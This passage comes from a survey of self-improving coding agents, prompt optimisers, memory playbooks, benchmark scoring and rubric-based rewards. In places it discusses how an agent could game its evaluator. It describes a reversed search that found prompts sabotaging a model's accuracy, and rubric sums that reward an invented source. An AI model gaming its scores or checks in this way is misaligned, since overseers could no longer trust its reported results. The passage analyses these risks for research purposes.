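| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench is two tasks out of 60, which is weak evidence of a better search. The time saving is much larger, but part of it comes from running evaluations and modifications in parallel. A longer run gives better evidence that the search produces real improvement. After 8,000 evaluations on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, accuracy had risen from 53.2% to 61.4%. On non-overlapping tasks from a related collection, it rose from 34.8% to 40.1%.

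The system's name refers to a theorem that links it to Schmidhuber's proof-based Gödel machine. If only the final agent matters, trials are repeatable, proofs use no budget and each modification uses one unit, then knowing the true CMP is enough to reproduce that machine's decisions. The true CMP is the expected performance of the best agent the subtree will eventually contain, whereas S / (S + F) only averages the results so far. The theorem therefore shows why CMP is a sensible target but doesn't guarantee anything about the estimate.

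### Choosing the final agent

At the end, the search has to return one agent, and the agents have faced different numbers of tasks. Ranking them by raw success rate would favour those that passed a few tasks by luck. The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead ranks each agent by a cautious estimate of its own success rate:

Quantile_ε [ Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) ]

In this formula, S and F count the agent's own passes and failures, not those of its descendants. The Beta distribution describes how plausible each true success rate is given those results, assuming every rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand. With ε = 0.05, the formula gives the 5th percentile, which the true rate exceeds with 95% probability. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) uses this percentile in a successor system that also revises its evaluators.

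A candidate that has passed 3 of 3 tasks has the distribution Beta(4, 1), so the probability that its true success rate lies below x is x⁴. Setting x⁴ = 0.05 gives a 5th percentile of x ≈ 0.47. A candidate that has passed 40 of 50 tasks has the distribution Beta(41, 11), whose 5th percentile is about 0.69. The second candidate ranks higher, although its raw success rate is 80% and the first one's is 100%. A candidate with a perfect record would need about eight passes to rank above it.

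This ranking protects against lucky samples but not against a faulty evaluator. If the tests accept bad patches, further testing reduces the noise in the estimate but does not remove the bias.

### Editing the procedure that makes the edits

The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change the handwritten procedure that turns evaluation logs into an instruction for the next modification. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hyperagents* that this fixed procedure is adequate for coding because repairing software and rewriting the agent's own code require the same skills. An agent that became better at writing poetry would not become better at editing its own code.

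Their system is a single editable program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which modifies both the task agent and itself. The archive works as before. In the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents and the evaluation remain fixed, so an agent cannot improve its score by changing how the system calculates it.

On the full Polyglot benchmark, the median score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. The two systems differed more outside coding. When the task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, accuracy on test papers rose from 0% to 71%, while the Darwin Gödel Machine stayed at 0%. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine with instructions written by hand for this task reached 59%, which was not significantly different from 71%. The starting score of 0% also exaggerates the gain, because it reflects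 answers in the wrong format rather than the first agent's ability to judge papers.

A separate experiment tested whether the meta agents had become better at making improvements. The researchers took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and a robotics task, froze their meta agents and gave each 50 iterations to build an agent that grades solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The resulting agents reached a median accuracy of 63%, compared with 0% for those built by the original meta agent. Transferring only the meta agent gave 62%, and transferring only the task agent gave 10%. The evolved meta agents had added records of each generation's scores and a memory of earlier changes. According to one entry, generation 55 judged papers most accurately but rejected too many, generation 64 was better balanced, and the next version should combine the two.

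This is good evidence that selection can improve the method of improvement, but weaker evidence that the benefit lasts. When the meta agents could keep changing for 200 iterations, those that started from a transferred hyperagent reached 64% and those that started from scratch reached 61%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

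### Written criticism as the signal

A patch that does not compile and a patch that repairs the wrong function may both score 0, but the compiler's error message distinguishes them. Reflexion (2023) uses this kind of information by having an agent write a reflection on each failed attempt and read it before trying again. *Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine Multimodal Semantic Memory* (2025) objects that such methods build context for single interactions and accumulate no lasting knowledge. That criticism applies less to later methods that turn lessons from failed attempts into a permanent prompt.

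GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) runs the current prompt on a small batch of tasks and collects a score and written feedback for each, such as error messages or the rubric criteria an attempt failed. A language model uses the prompt, attempts, scores and feedback to diagnose what went wrong and rewrite the prompt. GEPA then selects prompts using only their scores. If the new prompt scores better than the old one on the same batch, GEPA adds it to a pool and scores it on a separate validation set.

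The resulting prompts contain lessons that a score could not convey. In one task, an agent had to read a summary of one document and then search for a second. GEPA's prompt included an instruction to search for the wider region if the question was about that region but the summary gave the population of a small parish.

With Qwen3-8B, a small model, GEPA raised the average score on six tasks from 45.2 to 54.9. GRPO reached 48.9, although it used 24,000 attempts per task and GEPA averaged about 3,900. GRPO did better on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, with 38% against 32%. The comparison does not isolate the value of written feedback, because GEPA changed prompts while GRPO changed weights. But it does show that the proposer needed feedback from only 79 to 737 attempts for GEPA to reach its best results. GEPA used most of its remaining attempts to score candidates for selection.

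Always rewriting the prompt with the best average score can trap the search in one approach, and a prompt with a mediocre average may be the only one that solves a certain kind of task. GEPA therefore keeps any prompt that achieves the highest score on at least one validation task, unless another prompt makes it redundant, and is more likely to rewrite those that lead on many tasks. Across four benchmarks, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points when the search always rewrote the best prompt.

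In another experiment, the researchers reversed the score, so GEPA searched for prompts that made a model do worse without contradicting the task. The prompt it found added irrelevant facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because it copied a placeholder from the instructions instead of an answer. The same search can make an agent much better or much worse, depending on what the evaluator rewards.

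### Wrong verdicts in memory

Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) accumulates lessons in a long "playbook" that the agent reads with each task. One model plays three roles. The generator attempts a task, the reflector extracts lessons from what went well or badly, and the curator turns the lessons into short entries. Each entry has counters for how often the generator has marked it helpful or harmful. Ordinary code merges new entries into the playbook and removes duplicates.

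Adding entries one by one keeps a model from discarding most of its memory in a single rewrite. In one test of an earlier method, the memory had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent achieved with no memory.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also compared learning with and without the correct answers. The agent built its playbook either beforehand, on training tasks, or during the test itself:

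| Benchmark and time of learning | No playbook | With correct answers | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, before the test | 42.4 | 59.4 | 57.2 |
| Formula, before the test | 67.5 | 85.5 | 83.0 |
| Formula, during the test | 67.5 | 76.5 | 78.5 |
| FiNER, before the test | 70.7 | 78.3 | 71.1 |
| FiNER, during the test | 70.7 | 76.7 | 67.3 |

In AppWorld, the agent writes code to operate simulated applications such as email, and the code either runs or fails. That feedback was almost as useful as the correct answers. FiNER asks for one of 139 labels for items in financial documents, and a wrong label produces no error. Without the answers, almost all of the gain disappeared, and an agent that learned during the test did worse than one with no playbook. The model and method were the same throughout, so the most likely explanation is that the reflector could not reliably tell which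 labels were wrong. On Formula, which asks for financial calculations, the lack of answers did less harm.

Suppose the tests reject the bug agent's correct repair of the leap-year fault. A reflector given only the failure may treat the repair as wrong and store the rule "do not change the date arithmetic". The agent then reads that rule before every later task that involves dates. In weight training, one wrong score makes a small change among thousands of others, but in memory it can become an explicit instruction. The counters may eventually show that the rule is bad, but they depend on the agent's own judgment of what helped.

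A person can read a wrong memory entry and delete it, which is easier than removing an error from a model's weights. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also found that ACE could tolerate some harmful reflections, and that it performed worse than the original model only when every update was deliberately harmful. The FiNER result shows that unintentional mistakes can have the same effect when nothing corrects them.

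Later work also makes the procedure for building the playbook editable, much as hyperagents do for code. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) reports higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer attempts. Its playbooks range from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, depending on the task.

### Predicting a change before evaluating it

All these methods test each change to see whether it helps. Some recent systems first predict the result. One of these, AHE, records which tasks each edit should fix or break, then compares these predictions with the results and can undo the edit, according to *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026).

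Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026), in *Predict Before You Modify*, use the prediction earlier, while the proposer can still revise the change. They add a forecasting program, the Improvement Dynamics Model, to the hyperagent system. It reads the parent's results, the proposed code change and the history of earlier changes, and then predicts the outcome of each task. Its forecasts distinguish a wrong answer from a missing one, since these may get the same score but need different repairs. The meta agent receives the forecast and one chance to revise the change if

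ŷ − b < y

where ŷ is the predicted average score of the new agent, b is the forecaster's recent average error and y is the parent's actual score. The system then evaluates the new agent whatever the forecast. The method therefore saves no evaluations, but it aims to send better candidates to the evaluator.

Every five generations, the meta agent also uses past predictions and results to write a new version of the forecaster. The new version replaces the current one only if it predicts the next five generations' task results more accurately and predicts overall scores at least as well. On Polyglot, new versions predicted task results more accurately than the current ones in 19 of 28 comparisons.

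On Polyglot, the best score so far, averaged over 40 generations, was 46% higher than for ordinary hyperagents. The forecasts and revisions use extra computation, and with equal token budgets the advantage fell to 10.9%. On 166 held-out tasks, the selected agents gained 13.3 points over the starting agent, compared with 5.4 for ordinary hyperagents. Xie and colleagues also found that revising every change with a forecast worked better than revising every change without one, so the forecasts seem to help beyond the effect of revision alone. Each figure is the median of only five runs.

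AgentSquare, an earlier system, uses predictions to rank candidates so that fewer need testing. This can save more money, but a wrong prediction may eliminate a good candidate before it is tested. Both systems predict the evaluator's score, so an accurate predictor will also give high scores to candidates that the evaluator wrongly passes, and steer the proposer towards them.

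## Benchmarks as ready-made evaluators

The Darwin Gödel Machine, the Huxley-Gödel Machine and the hyperagents all took their scores from existing benchmarks. A benchmark saves the developer most of the work of building an evaluator because it supplies tasks, an environment for attempting them and a procedure for scoring the attempts. It usually also divides the tasks into sets with different uses.

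FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, is a simple example. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), each task is a problem with a definite answer, often an integer. The environment lets the model reason and run Python code using up to one million tokens. The model then submits a short program that returns its answer, and the scoring procedure gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong or missing one.

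The environment can affect the score as much as the tasks do. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports two scores for one OpenAI model on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles: 62.7% in the standard harness of the foundation that runs it, and 99.9% in a harness adapted to OpenAI's interface. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the adapted harness changes two settings to match real use more closely, and neither change targets the benchmark. A score therefore reflects both the model and the harness. To tell whether an agent's edits to its own harness helped, a developer has to keep everything else fixed, including time limits, token budgets and available tools.

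### What each split may influence

Developers usually divide a benchmark into training, validation and held-out tasks, and use the held-out tasks only to measure the result of the improvement process. The Red Queen Gödel Machine of Iacob and colleagues applies this division strictly. The meta agent may request results only on training tasks. The search uses validation scores to choose which agents to build on and which evaluators to replace. The researchers use the held-out tasks only after the search, to score the agents it selected.

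An agent that reads the results of its training tasks can write down lessons that fit only those tasks, such as a special case for 29 February 2028. Validation tasks expose such lessons, but a search that compares hundreds of candidates on the same validation tasks will favour some candidates that happen to suit those tasks. This is one reason why the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain shrank on the full Polyglot benchmark. The held-out set also becomes a second validation set if the developer looks at the held-out score, changes the method and runs the search again.

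A held-out result is stronger evidence of general improvement when the held-out tasks differ more from the tasks used in the search. In one of Iacob and colleagues' experiments, agents design the reward from which a simulated four-legged robot learns to move. The search scores the agents on how well the robot walks forward, and the held-out task is jumping. A random sample of other walking tasks would have shown only that the improvement extends to those kinds of tasks.

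Splitting the tasks doesn't help if the underlying model has already seen the held-out ones, as the Qwen model probably had with MATH-500. Nearly all FrontierMath problems are private, but OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to many of them. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares results on the problems OpenAI could see with results on those it could not. On Tier 4, the hardest level, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the 20 it could not. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the problems OpenAI could see and 42% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. The results give no sign that access helped, but a moderate advantage could easily go undetected with only 20 problems.

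### Four scoring procedures

| Procedure | What a good result establishes | What stays unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | The final answer matches the stored one | The reasoning, and whether the stored answer is right |
| Test suite | The program behaves as required in the tested cases | Untested cases, readability, and how the agent arrived at the patch |
| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from the permitted axioms | Whether the formal statement expresses the intended question |
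| Quality number | The candidate reached this value on the measured inputs | Whether a higher value is what the user wants |

Exact answers are easy to check, but requiring them limits the questions a benchmark can include. The mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath Tier 4 typically spent weeks on a research question and then compressed the result into one answer that a program could verify, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). An agent can sometimes reach such an answer without the mathematics behind it. When Tier 4 opened, AI models had collectively solved three of its problems, but their solutions relied on true assumptions that they had not justified. The grader can also be faulty. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a fault in the grader for one problem and had to mark earlier solutions again, according to the change log of its *FrontierMath Tier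 4 (v1, old)*.

A proof checker verifies every step of an argument. In Lean, the most widely used one in this research, the agent writes its proof in a formal language and a small core program called the kernel checks it. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* uses Lean to score attempts to prove or disprove 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all of them open in August 2026. A separate program accepts a proof only if it proves exactly the trusted statement, uses no axioms beyond Lean's standard three and passes a new kernel check run away from the agent's own files. The developer then has to trust only the kernel, the checking program and the sealed environment in which it runs.

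Other benchmarks of open problems require an object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that a specially written program can check. These checks give weaker guarantees. One benchmark accepts a formula if it agrees with a reference number to high precision, which is evidence, but not proof, that the formula is right. Another dropped two problems in July 2026 because its programs could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. By its own estimate, 10–40% of its problems have no solution of the required kind, so an agent can never pass them. In Lean, by contrast, an agent given a false conjecture can still pass by proving the negation.

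Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what the mathematician meant. An earlier project ran an agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems, one of which concerned the "density" of a set, a word with several mathematical definitions. The agent disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under another, and a third version remains open. Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős problems, therefore read every statement that software had translated into Lean for the new benchmark. Proof checkers also produce false fails when an agent finds a correct argument but cannot formalise it, often because Lean's library lacks a standard theorem that the argument depends on.

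Some tasks have no natural point at which an attempt passes. A faster program is better than a slower one, but nobody knows how fast the best possible program would be. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, handles such tasks with an evaluator V that assigns a number to each program p, and searches for

p* = argmax V(p)

The user provides a description of the problem, a simple starting program and the evaluator. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a cycle in which language models propose changes to programs from a database, and the system compiles and scores the results. The system adds only the top-ranked correct programs to the database, and later proposals draw on them. The search can preserve variety in properties such as program length to avoid settling on one design too early. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*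 (2025) adds that each evaluation has a fixed time limit, so total scoring time grows in proportion to the number of proposals.

The method has produced useful results wherever someone could write V. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) lists data-centre scheduling, simpler circuits for AI chips, matrix multiplication and more efficient training of language models. Other researchers used AlphaEvolve to establish new limits on how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best route in the travelling salesman problem. In May 2026, researchers working on homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it, applied the system to code for Google's own AI chips. AlphaEvolve improves programs rather than itself, but more efficient training could benefit the models that write its proposals.

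The score is only as reliable as the procedure that produces it. If V measures running time on 20 inputs and checks correctness on the same 20, a program that fails on other inputs can still get the best score. Users also find it hard to express everything they want in V. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that specialists who worked with AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering hidden constraints and finding scoring rules that would guide it towards valid solutions. In complex biology, clinical medicine and social science, a reliable V that takes few resources to run often doesn't exist.

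### Building a software task

Test suites are the main scoring procedure for coding agents, and software projects supply them in large numbers. The Qwen team's pipeline, which *The Verification Horizon* describes, turns a project's history into tasks. For the calendar that crashes on 29 February, it would work as follows:

1. The pipeline finds a change that the project accepted and that refers to a user's complaint. This one corrects the date arithmetic and adds a test for a leap day.
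2. It splits the change into a fix, which contains the new arithmetic, and a test patch, which contains the new test.
3. It restores the program to its state before the change and packs it, with the other software it needs, into a container that behaves the same on any machine. It also deletes later entries from the project's history, so that the agent cannot copy the fix.
4. It creates a script that runs the tests and returns pass or fail.
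5. It runs the script twice. With only the test patch added, the script must fail. With the test patch and the fix added, it must pass. If either result is wrong, an agent repairs the script and the pipeline tries again.

The agent in training then receives the complaint and the broken program, and the script scores its patch.

The last step shows that the script can distinguish the broken program from the one with the original programmer's fix. The agent's program will differ from both, so the script can still pass a bad patch or reject a good one.

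### Whether the tests match the task

The complaint often leaves out what the original programmer knew from private discussions or the project's conventions. The Qwen team found some instructions that were a few words long and others that referred to a chat the agent could not open. Some tests checked a function unrelated to the complaint.

The team therefore built a judge that evaluates the task rather than the agent. The judge is itself an agent that explores the project, runs commands and reads the tests, typically over about 25 turns. It then decides whether the instructions are clear enough to act on and whether the tests match them. The team runs the judge three times and takes the majority verdict.

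To measure the judge, the team compared it with human annotators. Precision is the share of tasks the judge approved that the annotators also approved. Recall is the share of tasks the annotators approved that the judge approved too. The following results are for Qwen-Max with three votes:

| What the judge could see | Clear instructions: precision | Recall | Matching tests: precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
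| Task and project only | 95.5% | 92.2% | 73.5% | 76.6% |
| Also worked examples | 100% | 85.7% | 78.7% | 78.7% |
| Also examples and the original fix | 100% | 83.1% | 75.9% | 87.2% |

The judge recognises clear instructions well but has more trouble with the tests, because it must work out from the code which behaviour they cover. The percentages in the last row correspond to 54 tasks whose tests the judge approved. The annotators agreed on 41, so about a quarter of the approved tasks still had tests that did not match. The sample is small, so a single task changes the recall for matching tests by about two points. For a large pool of tasks, the version with examples only is the better choice because it has the highest precision, although it rejects some good tasks.

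The team also found that defects are much more common among tasks that no attempt has solved. If the quality labels came from the judge, part of this pattern could be due to the judge mislabeling hard tasks as unclear. Even so, a developer who seeks challenging tasks by choosing those with the lowest success rates will probably collect many that no agent can solve as written.

A Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning on tasks filtered by the judge did better on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro than one trained without the filter, and about equally well on SWE-bench Verified. The size of the gain is uncertain because all three benchmarks score patches with tests from real projects, and OpenAI has found serious faults in the tests of two of them. A judge can evidently be useful even when about a quarter of its approvals are wrong, as long as the tasks it removes are worse on average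 than the ones it keeps.

### Saturation

A benchmark stops being useful once agents solve nearly all of it. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. GPT-5 Pro later solved six problems, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved. The problem's author, Jay Pantone, told QbitAI's readers that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own. Epoch declared the tier saturated.

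Part of the increase comes from repairs to the benchmark. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems in Tier 4 and removed another seven. The old version could mark correct answers wrong, so the earlier scores, which reached 38%, are not directly comparable with the later ones. But the repairs cannot account for most of the rise, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% on the corrected version and Astra then scored almost 15 points higher.

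Astra's score corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. A better agent could exceed it by one problem at most, so the benchmark can no longer rank candidates at this level. Saturation also reduces the learning signal for weight training. If an agent passes each task 97.6% of the time, all eight attempts in a group will pass about 82% of the time, and the agent learns nothing from those groups under the group-relative rule.

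A benchmark that is too hard also gives an agent little to learn from. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each of 68 Erdős conjectures, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. Astra resolved two, and the other models resolved none. Such a benchmark can reveal a major advance, but an agent learning only from its verdicts would receive almost nothing but failures.

### Verifiable and open-ended performance

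Training on checkable scores favours abilities that someone can check. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. It makes this point about AI research, where most evaluations of progress use tasks with easily checked results.

Their main evidence is an experiment from August by an overlapping group. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. Those papers' authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, but both of the papers they produced were clear rejections, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out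 of 6. The agents had proposed research directions much like the authors' own, then abandoned them after tests on small or artificial datasets. A repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways.

The agents lacked an evaluator, but they also failed to fix problems that were pointed out to them. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers over dozens of rounds. The reviewers never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human experts made later, but the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. Better feedback during the task would have done little because the agents could not produce a better version, though training against a reliable evaluator of research might have taught them to.

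Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. But METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has reported similar evidence. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

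These results show a gap at one moment, but they don't show that it is growing. Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI improving slowly at it. He finds rapid progress on many hard-to-verify tasks and estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on them. In his view, verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work but take longer, and some skill carries over from tasks that are easier to check. He concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than the rest.

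Both claims can be true. In METR's recent measurements, the length of task that AI can complete has doubled about every four months. If open-ended tasks follow the same curve two years late, they are six doublings behind, so when AI can handle verifiable tasks of 64 hours, it can handle open-ended ones of one hour. Two years later, the figures are 4,096 hours and 64 hours. The lag is still two years, but the difference has grown from 63 hours to 4,032. Researchers would have to give successive models the same kind of open-ended evaluation to find out whether open-ended work follows such a curve, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to do this.

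## Judging open-ended work with language models and rubrics

An answer key for the wood-stove report would have to list in advance everything a good report contains, which nobody can do. The question doesn't specify how much the reader knows about air pollution, whether the city can afford subsidies for cleaner heating, or how long the report should be. Two good reports can also reach different conclusions, one recommending a ban on health grounds and the other a gradual replacement scheme. Improving one quality can also worsen another. A report that answers every objection takes longer to read, and a web page with more features has a more crowded screen.

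Even experts often disagree about which of two results is better. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 16 people with at least a master's degree compared reports written by AI agents. At least three experts judged each of the 5,651 pairs. Two experts chose the same report 71.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They agreed more about law than about the arts or daily life. The pairs were harder to judge than usual because the researchers kept only the two best reports on each question.

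### Overall scores and comparisons

The simplest judge receives the question and a report and returns a score, typically from 1 to 10. Another kind receives two reports and picks the better one. Comparing reports avoids having to define what a 7 means, but GRPO needs a number for each attempt, and comparing every pair among eight attempts takes 28 judgments.

Lv and colleagues measured how often each method picked the report that most experts preferred. They also had each model write a rubric for the question and compared the scores that the two reports earned on it:

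| Model | Overall scores | Direct comparison | Rubric written by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.3% | 59.9% | 60.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.5% | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 54.0% | 54.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.8% | 53.7% | 56.1% |

Direct comparison had no advantage over separate scores. Rubrics did slightly better with every model, but the test set has only about 565 pairs, so each figure has a margin of error of about four points.

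The practical ceiling for a judge is higher than the 71.4% agreement between experts that Lv and colleagues use, because the judge has to match the majority rather than one other expert. All three experts agreed on 57.8% of the pairs and two of the three agreed on the rest, so the average expert sided with the majority about 86% of the time. That figure is somewhat inflated because each expert's own vote counts toward the majority, but a good judge could still exceed 71.4%.

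Xu and colleagues object that an overall score also leaves unclear how much each quality contributed to it, so a developer cannot tell whether a score of 7 reflects weak evidence or clumsy prose.

### Judges trained to reason

A conventional reward model is a language model trained to read an attempt and output a numerical score. A generative reward model writes an analysis before giving its verdict. Developers can train it by reinforcement learning, much as they train an agent on a verifiable task. The model assesses the same answer several times, and each assessment whose verdict matches a trusted label receives a reward of 1.

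*Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested judges of this kind on a small agent that answers questions by searching. One version learned from a fixed rule that passed an answer only if it contained the stored answer word for word. Another learned from verdicts by the original, unimproved model. In a third, the judge and the agent shared weights, so the judge improved along with the agent. Both judges produced more accurate agents than the rule did, and the judge with shared weights produced the most accurate one. The rule probably rejected many correct answers that used different wording.

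However, these questions had known answers, and the judge's training labels came from checks against those answers. To train a judge of reports the same way, a developer would need trusted verdicts on reports, such as the expert preferences that Lv and colleagues collected.

### Turning a rubric into a reward

A rubric breaks the judgment into smaller questions, but training still needs a single number. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out the usual formula:

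r(x, y) = Σ_j w_j c_j(x, y) / Σ_j w_j

Here c_j is 1 if the judge finds that attempt y at task x meets criterion j, and 0 otherwise, and w_j is the criterion's weight. Gunjal and colleagues give essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. A fourth kind, the pitfall, describes a mistake to avoid, and an attempt that avoids it earns 0.9. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a research agent on rubrics, also lets the judge give half credit. A verifiable task is the special case with one criterion, which a program checks.

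When a rubric score is a simple sum, strengths can make up for any fault. *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) prevents this with a veto. If the judge confirms that an attempt has fallen into a pitfall, the attempt loses all credit for its answer and for the criteria it met. Otherwise, its rubric score is the weighted share of the remaining criteria that it met.

The two rules can rank the same reports differently. Suppose report A on wood stoves is thorough but cites a study that does not exist, while report B is thin but honest:

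| Criterion | Weight | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a policy and gives evidence for it | 1.0 | Met | Met |
| Estimates the cost to households | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
| Compares the rules in other cities | 0.3 | Met | Not met |
| Pitfall: avoids invented sources | 0.9 | Not met | Met |
| **Weighted sum** | | 2.0 / 2.9 = 0.69 | 1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66 |
| **Veto rule** | | 0 | 1.0 / 2.0 = 0.50 |

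The weighted sum ranks A first, and the veto ranks B first. If these were the only two attempts in a group, GRPO would give the winner an advantage of +1 and the loser −1 under either rule, because it removes the scale of the scores. The sum would then reinforce the invented source as strongly as the veto would discourage it. Raising the pitfall's weight from 0.9 to 1.1 would also put B first, so a small change to one weight can change what the agent learns.

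A weakness of the veto is that a single wrong verdict can erase all of an attempt's credit. If a rubric has three pitfalls and the judge wrongly flags each one in 5% of clean reports, about 14% of clean reports will score zero.

Weighted sums also give the same reward to quite different attempts, as Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, point out. In the example, a report that meets only the first criterion scores the same as one that meets only the second and third. Their alternative comes from the statistics of standardised testing. It estimates an attempt's quality from the whole pattern of verdicts, using each criterion's difficulty and how sharply it separates good attempts from bad ones. In the standard form of such a model, an attempt of quality θ meets criterion j with probability

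σ( a_j (θ − b_j) )

where b_j is the difficulty, a_j is the sharpness and σ is the same function as in DPO. This assumes that better attempts are more likely to meet every criterion. The assumption fails where qualities trade off, since a more thorough report is less likely to meet a criterion about brevity.

Another option is to give the judge the whole rubric and ask for a single score from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results this way, although the weighted sum makes it easier to see why an attempt scored as it did.

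Tian and colleagues compute advantages by comparing the attempts in a group on each criterion separately, rather than combining the criteria first. They apply the resulting credit only to the text up to the sentence that supports the judge's verdict. A good cost estimate on page 3 therefore adds no credit to what the agent writes on page 8.

Developers often combine the rubric score with other rewards. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, weights the rubric at 0.5, format at 0.2, citation quality at 0.2 and sufficient use of search tools at 0.1. A report that meets none of the rubric's criteria could still earn up to half the reward.

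### Results of training on rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical questions and tested it on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. In one experiment, they trained on 3,500 of the conversations and held out 1,000 for the test:

| Training signal | Score on held-out conversations |
|---|---|
| Imitation of experts' answers | 20.4% |
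| Overall score from a judge | 23.9% |
| Overall score from a judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Compared with training on overall scores, adding a reference answer alone raised the result by 7.8 points, adding a rubric alone raised it by 8.1, and adding both raised it by 12.0. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that even their weakest rubric method significantly outperforms a judge with a reference answer, but a lead of 0.3 points doesn't support that conclusion. Model-written rubrics also beat human ones by too little to mean much. What appears to be the same configuration scored 37.2% in another of their comparisons, 1.3 points more than in this one.

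Careful weighting made little difference in these experiments. Removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2%. Using only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that a model writing a rubric struggles to predict which mistakes the agent will make. If so, a veto based on such pitfalls would rarely apply when it should.

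Training with rubrics improved results on HealthBench by up to 31% relative to training with overall scores. GPT-4o mini scored the attempts during training and also graded HealthBench, so part of that gain may come from the model learning to write answers that GPT-4o mini scores highly. GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, gives more independent evidence because it has an answer key. Training with rubrics improved accuracy there by up to 7% relative to training with overall scores, so the rubrics evidently taught the model more than how to score well with GPT-4o mini.

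Rubrics helped weak judges most. When a 7-billion-parameter judge scored attempts during training, adding a rubric raised the trained model's score by 4.7 points and brought it close to the scores of models trained with much larger judges.

Lv and colleagues trained the model that writes the rubrics. For each question, the model received a reward of +1 if its rubric ranked the experts' preferred report first and −1 otherwise, along with smaller rewards for the rubric's form and apparent quality. After training, Qwen3-30B-A3B picked the preferred report in 65.7% of test pairs, up from 58.5%. A fixed rubric that people wrote for all reports picked it in 48.8%, no better than chance.

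They then used different rubrics to train the same research agent and tested it on the 100 questions of DeepResearch Bench:

| Rubrics used in training | Score |
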